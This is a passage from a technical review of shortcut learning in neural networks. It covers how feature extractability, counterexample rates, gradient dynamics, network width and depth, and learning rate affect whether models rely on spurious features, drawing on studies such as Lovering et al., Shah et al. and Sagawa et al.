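| Some two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 | −9.4 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 | −10.1 |

Each training set had 200,000 sequences, initially half with both features and half with neither. The researchers then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with counterexamples, in which a 2 appeared without the intended feature. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, 200 counterexamples (0.1%) were enough for the network to make no errors. When it was the equality of the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

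The contrast is striking, but it is close to a comparison of two cases, because one intended feature is about as easy as the shortcut, three are hundreds of times harder, and none fall in between. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with wider variation would strengthen the result.

The two largest description lengths exceed 200,000 bits, which is what it takes to send the 200,000 binary labels without a probe. The probes for the two hardest features therefore did worse than no probe. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks. The result suggests that the LSTM struggled to learn these features even without a competing feature, so its errors on counterexamples may partly reflect an inability to learn them.

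The fixed first block held 0.1% of the labels. Sending them at one bit each takes 200 bits, which is about half or more of each easy feature's total. Without those bits, the ratio in the top row would be roughly 1.8 instead of 1.26.

### Twenty grammar tasks

For natural language, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. As a baseline they used an LSTM on top of fixed word vectors. The intended features came from three grammatical rules:

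- Verbs agree with their subjects.
- Words like "ever" need a suitable context such as a negation, so "no girl ever played" is fine and "a girl ever played" is not.
- A verb like "recognize" can lack an object only in certain constructions, as in "I know what you recognized" but not "I know that you recognized".

The spurious features were simpler properties, such as sentence length, the presence of particular words, tense, or whether nouns were singular. Combining them gave 20 pairs of features. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and the counterexample rates were the same as in the synthetic task.

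For each model, the researchers kept only the feature pairs in which the model could learn each feature separately with at least 90% accuracy. They then averaged the model's F-score, which falls when the model wrongly accepts or rejects sentences, over all counterexample rates and kinds of test sentence. The table gives the rank correlation across the pairs between this average and each of four measures of ease. A correlation of 1 means that the measure and the average rank the pairs in the same order.

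| Model | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(s) − MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LSTM on word vectors | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

In all four pretrained models, the easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the more the model used it. When the intended feature was clearly easier, BERT and T5 learned it even without counterexamples. This is the most direct evidence that models adopt the easier feature, because the training labels fit both features equally well and so could not have determined which one the models learned.

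The correlations leave a lot unexplained. For T5, the difficulty of the intended feature alone predicts the score better than either relative measure. The difference in bits predicts it better than the ratio in three of the four pretrained models, even though the difference is the worse choice for comparing models of different sizes. The samples are also small. With 20 pairs, an ordinary 95% interval around T5's 0.57 would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, and that calculation treats the pairs as independent, although many share a grammatical rule. Researchers in 2026 ran contests among 37 features, which allow for many more pairs.

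Lovering and colleagues found it hard to write sentences with the intended feature but not the spurious one, so they left them out of both the training data and the grammar tests. A model that accepts a sentence only when both features are present would therefore get every test sentence right. A high score shows that a model has stopped relying on the spurious feature alone, but not that it ignores that feature.

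### The trade between ease and counterexamples

The two studies' measures of the shortcut's reliability can be put on the same scale. A classifier that uses only the shortcut is right on every example with both features or neither, and wrong on every counterexample. If the counterexample rate is r, the classifier's accuracy on the training data is 1 − r. A 10% counterexample rate is equivalent to a predictivity of 0.9, so both studies examine the tradeoff between how easy the shortcut is to learn and how reliable it is.

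The harder the intended feature is relative to the spurious one, the more counterexamples the network needs before it follows the intended feature. Lovering and colleagues measured this directly in an earlier version of their paper, by finding the lowest counterexample rate at which a model's F-score passed 0.99. The rank correlation between that rate and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. These correlations are negative, as expected, because an easier intended feature should need fewer counterexamples. The LSTM baseline also followed this pattern (−0.58), though it hardly did on the averaged score in the final version.

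The rule predicts which of two pairs of features should need more counterexamples, but not how many either one needs. The experiments tried only seven rates, with none between 20% and 50%, which is too few to determine an exact curve. If a larger model had an ease gap of −2 where a smaller one had −3, the rule would predict that the larger model needs fewer counterexamples, but not whether it needs a tenth fewer or nine tenths fewer. Even that prediction assumes that the ease gap and the number of counterexamples needed are related in the same way in both models, but the evidence for this relation comes from comparing pairs of features within one model.

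### A probe that trains the whole network

Unlike Voita and Titov, Lovering and colleagues let training change every weight in the network when they measured description length. This makes their measure a good match for fine-tuning and probably improves the predictions.

But it also makes the correlation less surprising. In the grammar tasks, they estimated MDL(t) by training the model to separate sentences with both features from counterexamples, and fine-tuning requires the same distinction once the training data contain counterexamples. To some extent, then, the experiment shows that a distinction that is slow to learn alone is also slow to learn as part of a larger task. That may be why T5's score follows MDL(t) alone so closely.

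In the synthetic task, the researchers could check this indirect estimate against a direct one, which compares sequences that have only the intended feature with sequences that have neither feature. Both estimates gave the same order of difficulty for the four features, but for the hardest one the direct estimate was 607,000 bits and the indirect estimate was 398,000.

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes feature use. Their feature pairs differ in ease because they are made of different features, which may also differ in other ways. They held the learning rate, the batch size and the initial number of training sentences fixed for the pretrained models, so the results don't show whether the trade-off shifts with any of these. They suggest testing for causation by first training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then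 seeing whether the model adopts that feature more readily during fine-tuning.

### Retrieval models

Extractability does not always predict how a model performs. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, studied dense retrievers, which turn documents and search queries into vectors and rank documents by how well their vectors match the query's. They trained a retriever from each of 25 BERT models that differed only in random seed, and measured how easily a probe could read a person's gender and occupation from the vectors of biographies. Retriever training made both features easier to read and narrowed gender's advantage over occupation, though gender remained the easier one.

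On two standard sets of search questions, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, neither gender nor occupation extractability correlated with how well a retriever ranked the documents. But when the researchers looked only at questions that specify a gender, such as one asking for the first female prime minister of Finland, retrievers with more extractable gender information did better. On questions about people that do not mention gender, there was again no correlation.

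Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then removed the gender information that a linear classifier could find in the vectors. Scores on the gendered questions fell by about 5 points, and scores on the neutral ones did not change. The retrievers had been using the information, but only for questions that needed it. Scores also differed between questions about men and questions about women, and the removal did not change this gap. They conclude that the vectors did not cause the gap and suspect that the documents or the questions did.

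The rule concerns two features that compete to explain the same training labels, so these results do not contradict it. The retrievers had no such labels, and most of the benchmark questions do not depend on gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues infer from the narrower gap between gender and occupation that their retrievers should be a little less prone than BERT to use gender as a shortcut, but they did not test this on a task where gender and occupation compete.

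### What the tables show about size

None of these experiments shows whether the ease gap changes as models grow. Lovering and colleagues tested one version of each pretrained model, and the models differ in design, training text and training task. Any of these factors could explain the difference in one of the agreement tasks, where the earlier version of their paper reports 113 bits for the intended feature in BERT and 463 in GPT-2. T5 needed more counterexamples than BERT, but the researchers suspect this is because they attached a classification layer to T5 instead of using the text output it was pretrained on.

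The order of the features is the same in both of Hermann and Lampinen's networks, which is mild evidence that it is not specific to one design. But the two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, differ in much more than size. The researchers narrowed AlexNet's last hidden layers to 29 units for the seven-way image task and left the effect of that width for later work.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning on two sizes of GPT-2, but it reports description lengths only for the smaller one because of hardware limits.

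In the retrieval study, the extractability of gender and occupation varied widely among 25 copies of BERT that had the same size, design and training text. If one small and one large pretrained model have different ease gaps, the difference may therefore come from their random seeds. Separating the effect of size from this variation requires several pretraining runs at each size.

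## Why gradient training favours the easier feature

In fully ambiguous data, both features predict the labels equally well, so the preference for the easier one must come from how training adjusts the weights. A linear model with two features is enough to show the effect.

### Two features and a linear model

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is

x = y (a_s u_s + a_t u_t)

Here u_s and u_t are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each feature, and a_s and a_t are the features' positive strengths. Either feature alone is enough to predict the label, so the data are fully ambiguous.

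A linear model computes a score w·x and predicts its sign. Its *margin* on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Training starts from w = 0, and if the loss depends only on the margin, each step adds a multiple of yx to w. Because y² = 1, yx is the same vector for every example, namely v = a_s u_s + a_t u_t. The final weights are therefore c·v for some positive number c, and the margin on a training example is

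c (a_s² + a_t²)

If a_s is twice a_t, the spurious feature supplies 4/5 of the score, or 80%. On a conflict input where the intended feature points to +1 and the spurious one to −1, the score is

c (a_t² − a_s²) = −3c a_t²

so the model predicts −1 and follows the shortcut. Strength counts twice, because a stronger feature gets a larger weight and that weight then multiplies a larger input. If the spurious feature were only 10% stronger, it would supply 55% of the score and still decide every conflict input. The model has learned the intended feature, since it has a positive weight and would give the right answer if it appeared alone, but the shortcut outweighs it.

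Counterexamples change the solution that training converges to, but convergence may be slow. If the spurious feature points the wrong way in any fixed share of the examples, the linear model with the lowest squared loss ignores it. With a_s = 2, a_t = 1 and a counterexample rate of 10%, gradient descent corrects the slowest part of its error about 15 times more slowly than the fastest part. At a rate of 1%, it is about 156 times slower. If training stops early, the model will still rely on the spurious feature.

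A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses this for linear regression on high-dimensional Gaussian data, where the intended feature alone determines the label, apart from noise, and the two features are correlated but not identical. With enough data, the model does not rely on the shortcut on average unless a penalty is added. The penalty that gives the lowest error on data like the training set falls in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning a model for ordinary test accuracy can therefore make it rely partly on the shortcut.

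### Extra linear layers leave the shares unchanged

A deep linear network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in turn, W₁ first. The gradient for W₁ on any example is a column vector times the transposed input, and every input here is v or −v. After any number of steps,

W₁ = W₁(start) + p vᵀ

for some column vector p. Later layers can only combine the rows of W₁. If the initial weights are small enough to neglect, the whole network computes a multiple of v·x, and the spurious feature still supplies 80% of the score. The number of layers and their widths don't affect this. (The initial weights cannot be exactly zero, because then every gradient in a network of two or more layers is zero and training never starts.)

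Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove a more general result for data that a linear model can separate. A deep linear network trained with the logistic loss, the standard loss for two-way classification, converges to the same direction as the linear classifier with the widest margin. In the two-feature example, that direction is v.

Any effect of depth on perfectly redundant features must therefore come from nonlinearity. But nonlinearity alone is not enough. The formula for W₁ holds for any fully connected network, so a nonlinear network trained on these data with negligible initial weights also receives only v·x. Nonlinearity matters if the initial weights are large enough to affect the result, as in kernel accounts of a feature's "availability", or if the features differ in form, so that the inputs no longer lie on one line.

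### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied features that differ in form and measured each feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. Their simplest feature, a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, in which the classes occupy five alternating bands along a line, needs four.

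Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Of the d input coordinates, one separates the classes linearly, one has a 3-slab pattern and the rest are noise. Training starts from small random weights, adjusts only the first layer, uses the hinge loss (which is zero once the margin is large enough) and runs for a fixed number of steps. Afterwards, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the slab weights have barely moved.

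The theorem covers only a short training run, so it does not rule out that the network would learn the slab later. In the experiments, though, the networks effectively never used the complex features. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of all the complex features among the test examples, the networks separated the classes as well as before, but shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. This happened even with a 2,000-unit network and data that had 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the researchers removed the simple one.

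Image networks also favoured the easier feature. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zero always above a car and one always above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. They got 98% to almost 100% of training examples right, so they had probably memorized the exceptions instead of learning the complex features. If a network can memorize the exceptions, training gives it no further push to learn the intended feature.

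### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the example's margin. This factor is about 0.5 at the start of training, when m is about 0. It falls to 0.047 once one feature has raised the margin to 3, and to 0.007 at a margin of 5. A feature that the network has not learned by then gets very little gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, in the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

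In the linear model, the fading factor does not change the two features' shares, because it multiplies the growth of both equally. It matters in a nonlinear network if the intended feature takes longer to start growing.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength in binary classification with the logistic loss and a small weight penalty. The proof treats the network in the limit of infinite width, where its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. It also assumes that each feature belongs mainly to its own examples, with a slight overlap. Two perfectly redundant features would count as a single feature under their definition, so the theorem does not directly cover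 fully ambiguous data. Under the theorem, the network responds less to the weaker feature, though it may not ignore that feature entirely.

The better evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment that intervened on it. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on weights with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which limits how much confidence one feature can produce. They tested this on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but 10% of test images. They also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the best possible score from shape was 75%. The network got 23.7% of the test images right with ordinary training and 68.4% with the new penalty.

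When the researchers removed the digit and left only its colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both still relied on colour when it was the only cue. The network trained with the new penalty had also learned the shapes well enough for them to outweigh the colour. The researchers used the test images to choose training settings for this method and the others they compared, so the exact scores are optimistic.

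### How much counterexamples slow the intended feature

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates how much a shortcut slows learning of the intended feature when a fraction r of the examples are counterexamples. Suppose part of the network has learned the best prediction the shortcut allows, which gives probability 1 − r to the label the shortcut suggests. Each ordinary example then contributes r to the intended feature's gradient, and each counterexample contributes 1 − r. Since ordinary examples make up 1 − r of the data, the average contribution is 2r(1 − r), compared with ½ at the start. The gradient is therefore 4r(1 − r) times what it would be without the shortcut, or 36% when r is 10%, 4% when r is 1%, and zero for fully ambiguous data, where r is 0.

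The calculation assumes that separate groups of neurons learn the two features, which Qiu and colleagues observed but did not prove. They trained two-layer networks on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, and the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly even with only 1% counterexamples. Memorization does not help when every example is new, which may be why these networks recovered and those of Shah and colleagues did not. The neurons for the shortcut kept their weights when counterexamples were rare, but retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced those neurons' influence.

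### A shortcut against XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove what happens over a whole training run without assuming that the network has already split into two groups of neurons. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The intended feature is the XOR of the first two values (whether they differ), which no linear model can compute. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label except in counterexamples. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a fresh batch of examples at each step.

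1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
2. The shortcut's weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but the term that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d.
3. Once the margins on ordinary examples are large, the shortcut grows more slowly and the growth of XOR almost stops.

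A network trained with a shortcut present, for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without one, approaches 100% accuracy on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples as d grows. The proof requires small initial weights, large batches and a counterexample rate that shrinks faster than 1/log d. It does not establish whether the network would learn XOR with more training.

If the counterexample rate stays constant as d grows, the network can learn XOR later in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with 100 input values and 10 neurons. At high enough rates, some neurons switched to XOR while others kept the shortcut. They also derived the crossing time for an idealized single neuron. If its XOR weight starts at 0.01, the crossing time is about 13 time units at a counterexample rate of 10%, 59 at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. So the slower feature may be absent at one point in training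 and dominant later, and two models can differ only because their training stopped at different points.

Batch size may matter as well. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while SGD favours the intended feature. The analysis assumes that subnetworks for the two features already exist. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, networks trained with smaller batches relied less on the shortcut. These results don't necessarily conflict with the XOR theorem, which requires very large batches.

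### What should happen when a network gets wider

Most of these accounts predict that extra width makes no difference once a network is wide enough. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) give the clearest reason in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They prove that when a two-layer network starts from small weights, the neurons that matter early in training cluster around a few directions. The data determine these directions, whatever the number of neurons. Once the network has enough neurons for at least one to reach each direction, it behaves like a much smaller network.

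| Account | Widths it covers | Predicted effect of more width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with extra layers | any | none |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | any; complete once each direction has a neuron | none above that point |
| Shah and colleagues | up to roughly d² units | none |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | infinite only | no prediction for finite widths |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | from a power of log d to a power of d | none within the training time covered |
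| Qiu and colleagues | finite | may help a network too small for both features |

The experiments of Shah and colleagues fit the prediction over a small range of network sizes. With the 95% feature, test accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.9% in networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units each.

Even when the training data include counterexamples to the shortcut, a small network may never learn the intended feature, because neurons that have learned the shortcut use up part of the network, as Qiu and colleagues note. Extra width could therefore help, but it can also make the counterexamples easier to memorize, which would remove the gradient that teaches the intended feature. Bombari and Mondelli find that in a network with a fixed random first layer, changing the width is equivalent to changing the weight penalty of a linear model, so width can change the reliance on a shortcut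 even when the data stay the same.

All these accounts assume the features' relative ease and predict which feature the network will adopt. They cover linear, two-layer or infinitely wide networks trained from scratch, usually with one shortcut. None explains how pretraining a larger language model would change the strengths a_s and a_t in its activations, although researchers have tested differences in activations as one predictor in fine-tuning experiments.

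The two-feature model predicts that if a larger model reduced a_s/a_t from 2 to 1.2, the shortcut's share of the score would fall from 80% to 59%, but the larger model would still follow the shortcut on every conflict input. It would switch to the intended feature only when the ratio fell below 1. Features vary in strength across real inputs, so the switch would be more gradual, but a test that records only the model's answers could still miss most of the change in ease.

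## What width and depth do in networks trained from scratch

Most theoretical accounts predict that extra width stops mattering once a network is wide enough, and that extra linear layers do not change the shares of the intended and spurious features. Testing this requires keeping both features fixed while changing the network, and training from scratch, because larger models normally get more pretraining.

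### Setting reliability and ease separately

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data in which they could adjust a feature's predictivity and its *availability*, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the spurious feature and one for the intended feature. Each number follows a bell curve centred on the label's side of zero. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its number has the same sign as the label. It is 0.9 when the curve's centre is 1.28 standard deviations from zero, and 0.85 when the distance is 1.04.

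A fixed procedure turns the two numbers into a 100-value input. It multiplies each number by its feature's *amplification* (a_s or a_t), places each result along its own random direction and adds the two. Amplification plays the same role as the strengths in the two-feature linear model. Another setting, *nesting*, first passes a feature through layers of a random network, which a model must undo to recover the feature.

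Some reliance on the shortcut can be correct here, because two noisy features together can predict the label better than one. In the setting used to compare network sizes, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the intended feature has 0.9, and their random errors have a correlation of 0.6. The best classifier then gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the intended feature. To account for this, Hermann and colleagues test each model on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the hidden numbers, measure how much more closely its answers follow the shortcut than the intended feature, and subtract the same quantity for the best classifier. The result is the *shortcut bias*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a model that relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the best classifier does.

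Their standard network had a depth of 8, a width of 128 and a little over 100,000 parameters, and they trained it on 3,200 examples. When both features were equally predictive, it relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one case. Nesting had a similar effect. At equal amplification, networks relied more on a feature in plain form than on one passed through random layers.

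The pattern also held for images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on images of a circle whose colour carried the shortcut and a square whose colour carried the intended feature. The network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's area. When the circle was four times larger, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was the less reliable clue. Researchers can also adjust the area to make two goals equally hard.

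### Bias rises with depth

To test the effect of network size, Hermann and colleagues amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the intended feature but made it less predictive (0.85 against 0.9). They trained ReLU networks of various widths and depths and found that bias toward the shortcut rose with depth. They describe no trend with width, which is weak support for the theoretical prediction that width has little effect.

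They also compared activation functions, the operations that make a network nonlinear. In a network of depth 2 and width 128, with equal predictivity and an amplification ratio of 32, the bias was larger with ReLU or tanh activations than with none. A single hidden layer with either activation was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks had little.

The depth result comes from only one combination of amplification and predictivity, and every network trained with the same learning rate (0.01) for the same number of passes through the data. The networks are thousands of times smaller than the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Because amplification is a property of the input, the experiment shows that deeper networks relied more on the same shortcut, not that the shortcut became easier to extract from their activations.

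Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided four image networks into six blocks of layers each. They trained two copies of a network side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut, such as a handwritten digit in the corner that matched the label. The copies shared some blocks, and those blocks learned from only one copy's images. This let the researchers measure how much each part of the network added to the error on clean test images.

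They separate two kinds of damage. *Spurious feature encoding* is the extra error from early layers having learned from images with the shortcut, when the later layers also learned from such images. *Core feature forgetting* is the extra error that remains when the later layers learn from clean images but the early layers learned from images with the shortcut. No single block accounted for the shortcut. Shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding and deep layers mostly to forgetting.

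This suggests one way depth could increase reliance on a shortcut, since later layers can discard the intended feature after earlier layers have made the shortcut prominent. But Tsoy and Konstantinov compared blocks within networks of fixed depth, so they did not test the effect of adding layers. Their main results are also for networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the pattern varied a lot with the dataset and architecture.

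### Why linear networks come out nearly unbiased

Differences in the data explain why the bias in linear networks was small, while in the two-feature model a shortcut twice as strong as the intended feature supplied 80% of the score. In the two-feature model, the features agreed on every example, so infinitely many combinations of weights fit the labels equally well, and the trained model relied more on the stronger feature. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature makes some errors of its own, so a single linear rule has the lowest squared error. Amplifying the shortcut 64 times does not change that rule's predictions, because the model can use a weight 64 times smaller.

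The same reasoning explains why Bombari and Mondelli found no average reliance on the shortcut in linear regression without a weight penalty. When the solution is unique, the learned weights equal the true weights plus a term that comes only from label noise and averages to zero. A penalty changes this because it discourages the large weight that a weakly amplified feature needs.

Amplification still affects how quickly a linear model learns. If both features have a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut is 32 times as amplified, gradient descent corrects the slowest part of the model's error about 3,700 times more slowly than the fastest part. Hermann and colleagues trained for about 5,000 steps, so some bias could remain. They call linear models only "relatively unbiased".

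Bombari and Mondelli use a network with a fixed random first layer to show why a nonlinear network can behave differently. When the network has many more units than training examples, it makes almost the same predictions as a linear regression with a weight penalty, even if it was trained without a penalty. This built-in penalty depends on the activation function and on the ratio of input values to training examples. With 800 input values and 2,000 examples, a tanh network has a built-in penalty of about 0.05 and clearly relies on the shortcut. An almost linear activation gives a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

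Once a network's width is much larger than the number of training examples, adding units changes the equivalent penalty only if the researchers also add a penalty of their own. The effect of that added penalty shrinks as the network gets wider.

### Kernel accounts of availability

Hermann and colleagues support their experiments with a theory of very wide two-layer networks. Training in such a network depends on a fixed function, the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel's *eigenfunctions* are patterns that the network learns independently of each other, and each pattern's *eigenvalue* determines how fast the network learns it.

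Their theory assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, and it approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler formula. In that limit, a linear network can learn only one pattern, and a ReLU network can learn two. Changing one feature's amplification doesn't change the shape of the function a linear network learns. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the intended feature if a_s μ_s is greater than a_t μ_t, where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its bell curve from zero. Equally predictive features have the same μ, so the network is more sensitive to the more amplified one. A shortcut with predictivity 0.85 needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of an intended feature with predictivity 0.9 for the network to be equally sensitive to both.

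The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but predicts its size poorly. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks of infinite width, so it cannot explain why bias rose with depth.

The theorem for linear networks is weaker than the word "unbiased" suggests. Its linear function gives the shortcut a weight of a_s² μ_s and the intended feature a weight of a_t² μ_t, so the feature with the larger a × μ would still determine its prediction on a conflict input, as in the two-feature model. Rescaling a feature cannot change the function's shape because only one pattern is available. When the examples of each class lie close together, the features' separate errors disappear, so the features become redundant again. The experimental result is therefore better explained by the existence of a single best linear rule.

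*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the same kernel to study shortcuts that are easy to learn because they are common. It considers a linear network trained on clusters of examples, most of which share the shortcut. Patterns associated with larger clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues. The remaining error on a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time, so doubling the eigenvalue halves the time needed to reduce the error by a given fraction. Adding layers to a linear network multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the network learns all the patterns faster but in the same order.

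The larger cluster also has more influence after training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

π m / (V + π m²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its centre's distance from zero and V is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and V = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets about 6.5 times the weight of one with 5%. With V = 0.01, the ratio is only about 1.2. The imbalance therefore depends on how spread out the examples are within clusters and how common the shortcut is.

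This result is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding about linear networks. The weights in the formula belong to the linear function that best fits the training distribution, so most of this reliance would not count as shortcut bias on their scale. It can still cause errors when the shortcut stops predicting the labels. Lim and colleagues show that the shortcut can dominate a linear network even when training penalizes large outputs, the remedy Pezeshki and colleagues tested on coloured digits. Lim and colleagues also report that the pattern extends to ResNet-18 on real images, where shortcuts predicted the labels less well than the intended features but were more closely aligned with the top eigenfunctions.

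### Larger networks and rare groups

Two studies of *overparameterization*, making a network larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data, seem to disagree. Both use image datasets in which a shortcut predicts the label for most examples. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person has blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Researchers divide the test images into groups by label and shortcut, and report the *worst-group error*, which is the error on the group where the model does worst. That group is usually a rare one that contradicts the shortcut, such as blond men.

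Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger networks did worse on these groups. They trained with *reweighting*, which counts examples from rare groups more heavily so that every group contributes equally to the loss. On CelebA, they varied the width of a 10-layer network from 1 to 96. Worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, they trained a classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% for classifiers that fit all the training data. Average error fell with size on both datasets.

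Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the width and depth of several image networks and of BERT, using ordinary training without reweighting. In networks trained from scratch, worst-group error stayed about the same at every size. In pretrained networks, it stayed about the same on CelebA but fell with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words tend to signal a contradiction.

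The results are compatible because Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training, and the worst-group error was high at every size, over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Rare examples contribute so little to the ordinary loss that even a small network can follow the shortcut and ignore them. Reweighting increases the loss from errors on these examples. A small network cannot memorize them, so it has to learn something that works for them too, while a large one can memorize them and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

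| Training method | Starting point or setting | Worst-group error as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | from scratch | roughly constant (Pham and colleagues) |
| Ordinary | pretrained | falls on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, constant on CelebA (Pham and colleagues) |
| Reweighted | weak or no weight penalty | rises (Sagawa and colleagues) |
| Reweighted | strong weight penalty | lower for large networks than with a weak penalty; can still rise on CelebA (Sagawa and colleagues) |
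| Equal-sized groups | most common examples removed | falls (Sagawa and colleagues) |

A strong weight penalty helps large reweighted networks because it prevents them from fitting every training example. On CelebA, removing common examples until the groups were equal in size worked even better. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network.

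Sagawa and colleagues explain these results by counting how many examples a network must memorize. A network that uses the shortcut must memorize only the rare examples that contradict it, while one that uses a noisy intended feature must memorize every example that feature gets wrong or leaves uncertain. When counterexamples are rare and the shortcut is much less noisy than the intended feature, following the shortcut requires less memorization. They prove this for a linear classifier with one intended feature, one shortcut and many noise inputs that it can use to memorize examples. With a counterexample rate of about 0.05% and enough noise inputs, the classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds. Without any noise inputs, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter.

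In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, replacing the shortcut with noise removed the harm from extra size, and balancing the groups made larger networks do better than smaller ones. So size can increase reliance on a shortcut by increasing a network's capacity to memorize, even if neither feature becomes easier to extract. They leave open what happens when the intended feature is a more complex function than the shortcut, which is the usual case in studies of relative ease.

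### Learning rate as a confound

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates made networks rely less on shortcuts. The result held for simple networks on artificial data, for several image networks on coloured or combined images, and for a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds. In most experiments, they kept the learning rate constant and trained until the network fit every training example, so early stopping does not explain the greater reliance on shortcuts at low rates in those experiments.

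They attribute this to confident mistakes. Networks usually learn the shortcut first, so they get ordinary examples right and counterexamples wrong. A high learning rate quickly makes the network's outputs larger. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, larger outputs shrink the loss on correct answers exponentially but keep increasing the loss on wrong answers.

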